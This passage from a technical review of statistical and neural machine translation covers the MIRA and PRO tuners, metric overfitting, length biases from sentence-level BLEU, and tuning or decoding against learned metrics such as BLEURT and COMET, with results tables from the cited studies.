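where λ·h(e) is the candidate's weighted feature sum and B(e) its sentence-level BLEU. The good candidate e⁺, known as the "hope", scores well on both counts. The bad candidate e⁻, the "fear", is one that the model likes and BLEU does not, and so the one most in need of correction. Writing Δh for h(e⁺) − h(e⁻) and ΔB for B(e⁺) − B(e⁻), the update is

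λ_new = λ + η Δh, with η = min{C, (ΔB − λ·Δh) / ‖Δh‖²}

The required margin ΔB is the difference in BLEU between the two translations, so a much worse translation must have a much lower model score. The good candidate currently leads by λ·Δh, so the shortfall is ΔB − λ·Δh. C caps the step size so that one unusual sentence cannot change the weights too much.

With two features weighted (0.5, 0.5), a feature difference of (1, −2) and a required margin of 0.3, the good candidate's lead is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so it is behind and falls short of the margin by 0.8. The squared length of the feature difference is 1 + 4 = 5, so the uncapped step is 0.8/5 = 0.16 and the new weights are (0.66, 0.18). The lead is now 0.66 − 0.36 = 0.3, exactly the required margin, and no smaller change in the weights would achieve this. With a cap of 0.01, the weights would move only to (0.51, 0.48), and the good candidate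 would stay behind until later passes over the data moved them further.

Because the margin is a fixed amount of score, the overall size of the weights affects MIRA but not MERT. Small steps keep the weights near their previous values, which mildly regularises them. The system then translates with the average of all the weights from training, which limits the influence of the last few sentences. To compute B(e), Chiang and colleagues added each candidate's n-gram counts to a running total from recent sentences, which approximates corpus-level BLEU better than scoring the sentence alone.

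Chiang, Knight and Wang's *11,001 New Features for Statistical Machine Translation* (2009) used MIRA to add large numbers of features to two strong Chinese-English systems. The system that builds translations from nested phrases gained 1.5 BLEU points, and the one that uses syntax trees gained 1.1. Both gains were statistically significant, but they reflect the new features and the new tuner together. MIRA was also hard to adopt, because the online version needs the decoder inside the training loop and is difficult to spread over many machines. Among the papers from the field's main conference in 2010, Hopkins and May counted 15 that tuned with MERT and one that used MIRA.

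### PRO

Hopkins and May, of the translation company SDL Language Weaver, wanted a method that anyone with a MERT set-up could add in a few hours. Their method, pairwise ranking optimization (PRO), keeps MERT's outer loop of decoding and merging n-best lists, and replaces only the search for weights. It turns tuning into the classification problem of deciding which of two candidate translations of the same sentence is better.

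PRO turns the pair from the MIRA example into two training examples, the difference (1, −2), labeled "better", and its negation (−1, 2), labeled "worse". The weights (0.5, 0.5) give the first difference a score of −0.5, so they rank the pair incorrectly. Any weights in which the first is more than twice the second rank it correctly. An off-the-shelf linear classifier searches for weights that rank as many pairs as possible correctly across the development set, and the decoder can use them directly.

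Using every pair would be impractical, since 1,500 candidates for one sentence make more than 1.1 million pairs. PRO samples 5,000 pairs per sentence, drops those whose BLEU scores differ by less than 0.05 (on a scale from 0 to 1), and keeps the 50 with the largest difference. Training therefore focuses on telling good translations from bad ones rather than ranking nearly equal ones. To score single sentences, PRO uses a smoothed approximation of BLEU, which can affect the length of the output. To keep the weights stable, Hopkins and May moved them only a tenth of the way towards the classifier's answer in each round.

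They compared the three tuners on phrase-based and syntax-based systems in three language pairs. The table gives BLEU on the test sets.

| System | MERT, 15–19 features | MIRA, 15–19 features | PRO, 15–19 features | MIRA, extended | PRO, extended | Extended features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Urdu-English, phrases | 17.7 | 17.9 | 18.2 | 17.8 | 18.1 | 2,250 |
| Arabic-English, phrases | 41.2 | 41.1 | 41.1 | 41.7 | 41.9 | 6,333 |
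| Chinese-English, phrases | 22.2 | 22.5 | 22.5 | 22.6 | 22.7 | 1,828 |
| Urdu-English, syntax | 21.4 | 22.3 | 22.2 | 22.8 | 22.8 | 277 |
| Arabic-English, syntax | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.0 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 352 |
| Chinese-English, syntax | 22.7 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 23.3 | 23.5 | 517 |

With the small feature sets, the tuners scored similarly except on the Urdu-English syntax system. With the extended sets, MERT failed, with BLEU near zero in every round. The comparison is slightly unfair to MIRA, because Hopkins and May picked its candidates from 30-best lists, which other tests suggested lowered scores by 0.1 to 0.3 points. PRO's test scores also varied less than MERT's, with standard deviations of 0.05 and 0.13 over five repeats of the small Urdu-English phrase system.

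More features did not always help, even with MIRA and PRO, which were designed to handle many of them. When the Urdu-English phrase system went from 15 features to 2,250, its development score rose by more than a point with either tuner, but its test score fell by 0.1. The development set had 923 sentences, fewer than half the number of features, so this looks like the overfitting that Och had expected.

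### Batch MIRA and the shared tasks

Cherry and Foster, at the National Research Council Canada, asked whether MIRA needed the decoder inside its training loop. Their batch version keeps MERT's outer loop and, in each round, runs MIRA for 30 passes over the stored candidates, so it is as easy as PRO to add to a MERT set-up. They compared eight tuners on French-English, English-French and Chinese-English, using sets of 7, 18 and up to 6,848 features. They ran each tuner five times, once on the full development set and four times on random samples of about 90% of it, and averaged the test scores.

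Most of the tuners scored similarly with 7 features. The scores for the larger feature sets are below. Minimum risk training optimises a probability-weighted average over the candidates, like Och's smoothed error count. The structured SVM minimises a margin-based loss over the whole development set.

| Tuner | Fr-En, 18 | En-Fr, 18 | Zh-En, 18 | Fr-En, large | En-Fr, large | Zh-En, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
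| MERT, n-best | 40.29 | 40.02 | 31.58 | – | – | – |
| MERT, lattice | 40.39 | 40.13 | 32.39 | – | – | – |
| MIRA, online | 40.59 | 40.44 | 32.58 | 40.74 | 40.45 | 32.52 |
| MIRA, batch n-best | 40.64 | 40.35 | 32.50 | 40.75 | 40.52 | 32.61 |
| MIRA, batch lattice | 40.65 | 40.45 | 32.77 | 40.78 | 40.59 | 32.82 |
| PRO | 40.50 | 40.05 | 32.30 | 40.59 | 40.01 | 32.83 |
| Minimum risk | 40.57 | 40.30 | 32.52 | 40.60 | 40.47 | 32.79 |
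| Structured SVM | 40.56 | 39.96 | 32.70 | 40.52 | 40.21 | 33.04 |

Batch MIRA on lattices did best in all three comparisons with 18 features and in two of the three with the large set. With 18 features it scored 0.36 to 1.19 points higher than n-best MERT, and adding thousands of features gained it at most another 0.14. In these experiments, then, the newer tuners helped mainly by setting a moderate number of weights better. On Chinese-English with 18 features, n-best MERT's scores had a standard deviation of 0.42, against 0.06 for batch MIRA on lattices. Lattice MERT closed about two thirds of the gap in mean score between those two tuners, but much less of it in the other two translation directions.

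PRO performed worse than in Hopkins and May's tests, particularly on English-French. Cherry and Foster could not find settings for the 5,000-pair sampler that worked in every language pair and used a variant that draws 100 pairs. They also pointed out that PRO weights all correctly ordered pairs equally, although many have little effect on which candidate ranks first.

Neubig and Watanabe's count of Workshop on Machine Translation systems is a better guide than published comparisons to what people chose when they needed a working system. As MERT's share declined, MIRA's rose from zero in 2011 and 2012 to 20% in 2013 and 27% in 2014. Ranking methods such as PRO never passed 8%. In the category with restricted training data, MERT had tuned every system that human judges placed first in at least one language pair in 2011 and 2012. MIRA had tuned 75% of these top systems in 2013 and MERT 25%,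 and in 2014 each had tuned half. Strong teams may have adopted MIRA sooner, so these shares don't prove that it made the systems better.

The choice of tuner depended largely on the number of features. Teams generally stayed with MERT for up to about 20 features and used MIRA for up to several hundred. The few teams that used tens of thousands or more usually trained the weights with gradient methods. They often then condensed the features into a handful of summary scores and weighted those with MERT.

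## What tuning to a metric did to translation quality, 2003 to 2026

In his 2003 paper, Och expected better metrics to lead directly to better translations, since developers could tune their systems to them. He also warned that weaknesses in a metric "might be exploited", raising scores without improving the translations. This is called metric overfitting. The system scores higher on the metric it was tuned to, even on new sentences, but does not improve according to human judges or other metrics.

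A larger development set reduces development-set overfitting because the quirks of individual sentences average out. It does not reduce metric overfitting, since it only gives a more precise estimate of the weights that score best on a flawed metric.

Cer, Manning and Jurafsky (2010), in *The Best Lexical Metric for Phrase-Based Statistical MT System Optimization*, give the example of tuning to BLEU without its brevity penalty, which would probably produce absurdly short translations. For the earlier reference, "the chinese delegation will fully support the presidency", the output "the chinese delegation will" has perfect n-gram precision. Without the penalty it would score 100, while the full sentence with "the chair" in place of "the presidency" would score 75. The penalty lowers the short output's score to 29.

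### Asking people to compare tuned systems

By 2010 several newer metrics had correlated better with human judgments than BLEU had. Translation edit rate (TER) is the number of edits needed to turn the output into a reference, as a percentage of the reference length. Moving a block of words counts as one edit. TERp extends TER by also recognising synonyms and paraphrases. METEOR matches word stems and synonyms, and by default it favours recall, the share of the reference that the output covers.

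Cer and colleagues used MERT to tune the same phrase-based systems to each of these metrics, with 14 weights for Chinese-English and 16 for Arabic-English. These are some of the Chinese-English test scores:

| Tuned to | BLEU | NIST | TER (lower is better) | Word error (lower is better) | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 31.8 | 12.1 | 76.8 | 66.8 | 43.3 |
| NIST | 31.7 | 12.4 | 75.2 | 65.8 | 43.1 |
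| TER | 28.8 | 12.7 | 71.3 | 63.9 | 38.7 |
| Word error | 29.9 | 12.6 | 71.9 | 63.8 | 39.8 |
| METEOR, default | 30.0 | 11.5 | 84.7 | 71.5 | 44.7 |
| METEOR, precision and recall equal | 32.0 | 12.4 | 74.9 | 66.1 | 42.8 |

As in Och's experiment, systems did best on metrics similar to the one used in tuning, but how much they lost on other metrics varied greatly. Compared with tuning to BLEU, tuning to default METEOR raised the METEOR score by 1.4 points, but the translations needed 8 more edits per 100 reference words. Giving precision and recall equal weight in METEOR eliminated those extra edits.

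Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw two translations and a reference, and chose the translation that was easier to read and better conveyed the meaning. Each comparison covered 200 sentences, with three votes per sentence. For Chinese-English, the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the TERp-tuned one for 57.5% of sentences (p = 0.02). They also preferred a system tuned to a version of METEOR fitted to human rankings to the TERp-tuned one, for 60% of sentences. For Arabic-English, the BLEU-tuned and TERp-tuned systems were practically level, but the workers preferred the BLEU-tuned system to the METEOR-tuned one for 62% of sentences (p < 0.001).

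Cer and colleagues concluded that BLEU and NIST were still the best general choices for tuning, but the human evidence for this ranking is thin. Only the three preferences just listed, out of 25 comparisons, reached p < 0.05, and at least one would be expected to do so by chance. Only the Arabic-English preference for BLEU over METEOR would survive a standard correction for that many tests. An unlucky optimizer run could also account for some of TERp's poor showing, because results varied widely between runs. Over five Chinese-English runs, the BLEU scores of TERp-tuned systems had a standard deviation of 2.5 points, compared with 0.3 for BLEU-tuned systems. The study better supports a more modest conclusion, that tuning to a metric that correlated better with human judgments did not reliably produce better translations.

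In 2011, the Workshop on Machine Translation (WMT) ran an *Invitation-only Task* for metric developers. The organisers supplied a fixed system, a development set and a MERT program, and each team added its own metric and returned the resulting weights. Human judges then compared the systems' English translations of 883 Urdu sentences. The BLEU-tuned system won or tied 79% of its comparisons, and five of the six systems tuned to the teams' metrics scored between 68% and 76%. The sixth produced overlong, faulty output and scored 5%, possibly because of a programming error.

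Nearly half the comparisons between systems were ties, about twice the usual rate for European languages. If only outright wins count, the 68% system is even with BLEU. Urdu-English output was still poor, so the judges may have found it hard to choose between translations.

### Two metrics that did better than BLEU

The 68% system was tuned to TESLA-F, a metric from the National University of Singapore. Its developers, Liu, Dahlmeier and Ng, got a very different result on European languages in *Better Evaluation Metrics Lead to Better Machine Translation* (2011). They used the same decoder as the Urdu task and tuned it to BLEU, TER, TESLA-F and the simpler TESLA-M. TESLA-M matches n-grams as BLEU does, but gives partial credit for synonyms, puts more weight on recall, and cuts an n-gram's weight to a tenth for each function word it contains, such as "the" or "of". Four judges per language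 pair ranked the outputs for 200 sentences, in random order.

| Into English from | Preferred TESLA-M tuning | Preferred BLEU tuning | Agreement between judges (kappa) | Change in BLEU with TESLA-M tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | 52.1% | 29.1% | 0.53 | −2.3 |
| Spanish | 50.6% | 31.0% | 0.42 | −3.9 |
| German | 36.9% | 28.1% | 0.10 | −4.1 |

Kappa is 0 when judges agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they always agree. All three preferences were significant at the 1% level, though the judges of the German translations hardly agreed. The French and Spanish preferences would remain significant even if the four judgments of each sentence counted as one. In all three languages, people preferred the system with the lower BLEU score, so a researcher who relied on BLEU would have rejected the better system.

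The BLEU-tuned systems averaged 22.4 words per sentence, close to the human translators' 22, while the TESLA-M-tuned systems averaged 26.6. Even so, the BLEU-tuned translations often felt too short to Liu and colleagues, because the translations dropped function words and used short paraphrases. In one French-English example, tuning to BLEU gave "without money" where tuning to TESLA-M gave "without this money". BLEU's brevity penalty depends only on the total number of words, so it does not penalize small omissions that extra words elsewhere offset.

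Lo, Addanki and colleagues tested tuning to MEANT in *Improving machine translation by training against an automatic semantic frame based evaluation* (2013). MEANT runs an automatic semantic parser on the output and the reference and compares the events and participants found in each. Two evaluators each chose the most adequate of three English translations for 150 sentences from Chinese web-forum posts and 150 from Chinese newswire. On the forum posts, they chose the MEANT-tuned system 59 and 68 times and the BLEU-tuned system 47 and 42 times, a difference that was significant at the 95% level. On newswire, they chose the MEANT-tuned system 55 and 56 times and the BLEU-tuned system 37 and 42 times, which Lo and colleagues reported as significant only at the 80% level.

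Tuning to MEANT lowered BLEU by 3.9 points on newswire and 1.7 on the forum text. It also barely raised the MEANT score, from 0.1667 to 0.1676 on newswire and from 0.1711 to 0.1727 on the forum text. These gains are so small that better semantic structure, as MEANT measures it, may not explain the evaluators' preference.

In each of these studies, the developers of the winning metric ran the comparison, and Cer and colleagues had tried neither metric. The results are therefore compatible. Some metrics were better than BLEU for tuning some systems, as Och had hoped, but developers could identify them only by tuning to them and asking people to judge the output.

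### Why correlation is not enough

A correlation study tests whether a metric ranks the translations of existing systems as people do. Tuning instead changes the translations by searching for weights that raise the score. Weights that exploit errors in the metric can raise it as effectively as weights that improve the translations.

In a simple model, a translation's score is its true quality plus an independent error, and both are normally distributed. If the correlation between score and quality is ρ, then on average only a fraction ρ² of a translation's lead in score reflects better quality. That fraction is 81% for a correlation of 0.9 and 25% for a correlation of 0.5. The correlations published in support of a metric are usually high because they compare whole systems, whose scores average over thousands of sentences. Liu and colleagues cite figures from 2010 of 0.93 for TESLA-M, 0.90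 for TERp and 0.89 for BLEU on translation into English. The correlation is much weaker for single sentences, and tuning works by changing which candidate is chosen for each sentence.

In this model, tuning still helps on average, but the score overstates the improvement. Tuning can do harm when adjusting the weights can raise the score through a systematic error in the metric. For example, BLEU without the brevity penalty does not penalize output for being too short. It might still rank existing systems well if their outputs were all about the same length, but tuning could then move the word-penalty weight until the output was far shorter than anything in the correlation study.

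A metric's advantage can also lie in something the system cannot change. TER correlates better with human judgments than word error rate does because it allows for reordered phrases. Cer and colleagues found that tuning to either gave nearly the same scores, and suggested that their phrase-based system lacked the features or structure to use the difference. Liu and colleagues found something similar with another type of system. Although BLEU and TER work on quite different principles, the versions tuned to them gave different translations for only 31% of the French sentences, compared with 90% for the versions tuned to BLEU and TESLA-M.

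### Length biases

The clearest case of a tuner exploiting a flaw in its objective involved PRO, which approximated BLEU for individual sentences with BLEU+1. This score adds one to both the matching and total n-gram counts before computing each precision. Users noticed that PRO's translations were too short. In *Optimizing for Sentence-Level BLEU+1 Yields Short Translations*, Nakov, Guzmán and Vogel (2012) traced most of the problem to two properties of BLEU+1.

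One problem is that BLEU+1 smooths n-gram precision but not the brevity penalty. It adds a matching n-gram to the counts, which amounts to assuming that the reference contains an extra word, but it still computes the penalty from the original reference length. This raises precision without raising the length the output has to reach, so the penalty matters relatively less.

The other is that each sentence is scored alone. Suppose two references have ten words each and the outputs have nine and eleven. Corpus-level BLEU compares 20 words with 20 and applies no brevity penalty. A sentence-level score multiplies the nine-word output's score by 0.89 but doesn't reward the eleven-word output for its extra word, so making one sentence longer can't offset the penalty on a short one elsewhere.

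Nakov and colleagues exchanged the scores to separate the effect of the score from that of the tuner. The table gives output length relative to the references on three Arabic-English development sets. The last two use the same pair of datasets with their roles reversed.

| Tuner and score | NIST | Talks | Talks, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRO, BLEU+1 | 0.981 | 0.958 | 0.952 |
| PRO, BLEU+1 with corrected penalty | 0.988 | 0.987 | 0.991 |
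| PRO, corpus-level BLEU | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| MIRA, BLEU+1 | 0.986 | 0.983 | 0.974 |
| MIRA, corpus-level BLEU | 1.006 | 1.002 | 0.998 |
| MERT, corpus-level BLEU | 0.997 | 1.005 | 1.003 |

PRO produced translations of the right length when it optimised corpus-level BLEU, and optimising BLEU+1 made MIRA's output too short. The score was therefore the main cause of the short output. PRO's way of selecting pairs may also have contributed, because its output was shorter than MIRA's with the same score.

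The corrected version also adds one to the reference length in the brevity penalty. It keeps PRO's sentence-by-sentence training and raised test BLEU by 0.20, 0.04 and 0.65 points. Nakov and colleagues tried several other corrections, some of which made the output too long. They advised developers to use whichever correction brought the length ratio on the development set closest to 1.

Even with exact corpus-level BLEU, the development set affects output length in a way that has little to do with quality. In *Analyzing Optimization for Statistical Machine Translation*, Guzmán, Nakov and Vogel (2015) measured verbosity, the number of reference words per source word, which depends partly on the translator's style. When they tuned with MERT on sets of differing verbosity, the verbosity of the output on new text closely followed that of the development set, with correlations of 0.95 to 0.98.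 PRO was also sensitive to source sentence length. They attribute this to BLEU+1, where adding one changes small counts the most, so the preference for short output is strongest when the development sentences are short.

With the same models and test sets, the wordiness of the development references could change scores by two or three BLEU points, more than most papers of the period reported for a new method. For Arabic-English with several references, MERT scored 47.9 when tuned on the least verbose half of the development sentences and 50.3 when tuned on the most verbose half. PRO scored 47.6 and 50.8. Guzmán and colleagues recommended a verbose development set for PRO and, for MERT, one whose sentences are close in length to those of the test set. Neither of these studies of length included human judgments, so their BLEU gains do not show that readers would have noticed an improvement.

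### Neural systems trained on a metric

Neural translation systems replaced the separately trained models, and the handful of weights that combined them, with a single network that predicts the output word by word. Standard training maximises the likelihood of the reference translations, not the metric score, so it brought back the mismatch between training and evaluation that Och had tried to remove in 2003.

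Researchers at Google tried to remove it again with reinforcement learning, as they describe in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016). They first trained the network by likelihood, then continued with an objective that included the expected reward:

Σₛ Σₑ p(e | fₛ) · r(e, rₛ)

Here p(e | fₛ) is the probability the network gives to translation e, and r(e, rₛ) is a score for e against the reference rₛ. The formula has the same form as Och's smoothed error count, but training maximises a reward and adjusts the whole network. The researchers kept a small likelihood term in the objective for stability.

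BLEU works badly on single sentences, so the reward was a substitute called GLEU. GLEU is the smaller of precision (the share of the output's one- to four-word sequences that match the reference) and recall (the share of the reference's sequences that the output matches). All 10 sequences in the fragment "the chinese delegation will" match, so its precision is 1, but the reference has 30 sequences, so its recall and its GLEU are 0.33. The full sentence ending in "the chair" scores 0.77.

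On English-French, this training raised BLEU from 38.95 to 39.92, averaged over eight models. On English-German it gained about 0.4 points on the development set and lost 0.07 on the test set, which is development-set overfitting. The English-French gain did carry over to new sentences, so the researchers could ask whether people saw it too. Raters scored 500 sentences from 0 to 6, using combinations of eight models:

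| English-French system | BLEU | Human rating |
|---|---|---|
| Best phrase-based system | 37.0 | 3.87 |
| Neural, likelihood training | 40.35 | 4.46 |
| Neural, with reinforcement learning | 41.16 | 4.44 |
| Human translation | – | 4.82 |

The move from phrase-based to neural translation raised BLEU by 3.35 points and the human rating by 0.59. Reinforcement learning then raised BLEU by another 0.81 points. At the same rate, this should have added about 0.14 to the rating, but the rating fell by 0.02. The researchers suggested three possible reasons: the small sample, a BLEU gain too small for raters to notice, and a mismatch between BLEU and quality. The experiment could not show which of these was responsible, and because of this doubt the researchers did not use reinforcement learning in their tests on Google's production data.

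### Learned metrics in decoding

Later work often leaves the network as it is and uses a metric to choose among its outputs. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system samples N translations and selects the one that agrees best with the others:

ê = argmaxₑ (1/N) Σₑ′ u(e, e′)

The samples e′ replace the references, and u is a metric. In *High Quality Rather than High Model Probability*, Freitag, Grangier and colleagues (2021) used BLEURT, a neural network trained to predict human ratings, as u. Human evaluators rated the resulting translations significantly higher than those from ordinary decoding, although their BLEU scores were lower and their probabilities under the translation model were much lower. As with TESLA, optimising a metric other than BLEU improved the translations in a way that BLEU scores did not reflect.

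Patrick Fernandes and colleagues compared this approach with re-ranking in *Quality-Aware Decoding for Neural Machine Translation* (2022). One version re-ranks an n-best list with a fixed quality score that needs no reference. Another tunes the re-ranker to maximise COMET, a learned metric that uses references. This tuning problem is close to the one MERT was designed to solve. In human evaluation, tuned re-ranking, minimum Bayes risk decoding and the two combined consistently improved on ordinary decoding, especially with the smaller of two translation models. The combination was the best system in two of four language pairs.

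But optimising a learned metric usually made it a less reliable measure of translation quality. Its correlation with human ratings fell, and it no longer ranked the systems reliably. Tuned re-ranking with COMET was the exception. Optimising a metric can therefore improve translations while making the metric a poor measure of how much they improved.

A common precaution is to evaluate with a different metric from the one used for optimisation. *Quality-Aware Decoding* (2025) does this when it compares re-ranking with its own method, which builds quality estimates into the search. The re-ranker uses a reference-free version of the metric XCOMET, and the evaluation uses a larger, reference-based version and MetricX, another learned metric.

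In *Adding Chocolate to MINT*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) found that evaluating with a different metric from the one optimised may not be enough. They call using the same or related metrics in both development and evaluation "metric interference", and studied two common cases: filtering training data with a metric and using one during decoding. In both, interference strongly distorted the scores of individual translations, even under metrics that nobody had optimised directly. Learned metrics may share architectures and training data, so they can also share errors.

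Pombal and colleagues proposed a correction, MINTADJUST, and tested it on data from the 2024 Workshop on Machine Translation. It ranked translations and systems more accurately than leading metrics in most language pairs, and its advantage was clearest among high-quality systems. It also outperformed AUTORANK, the combination of metrics that the workshop's organisers had used.
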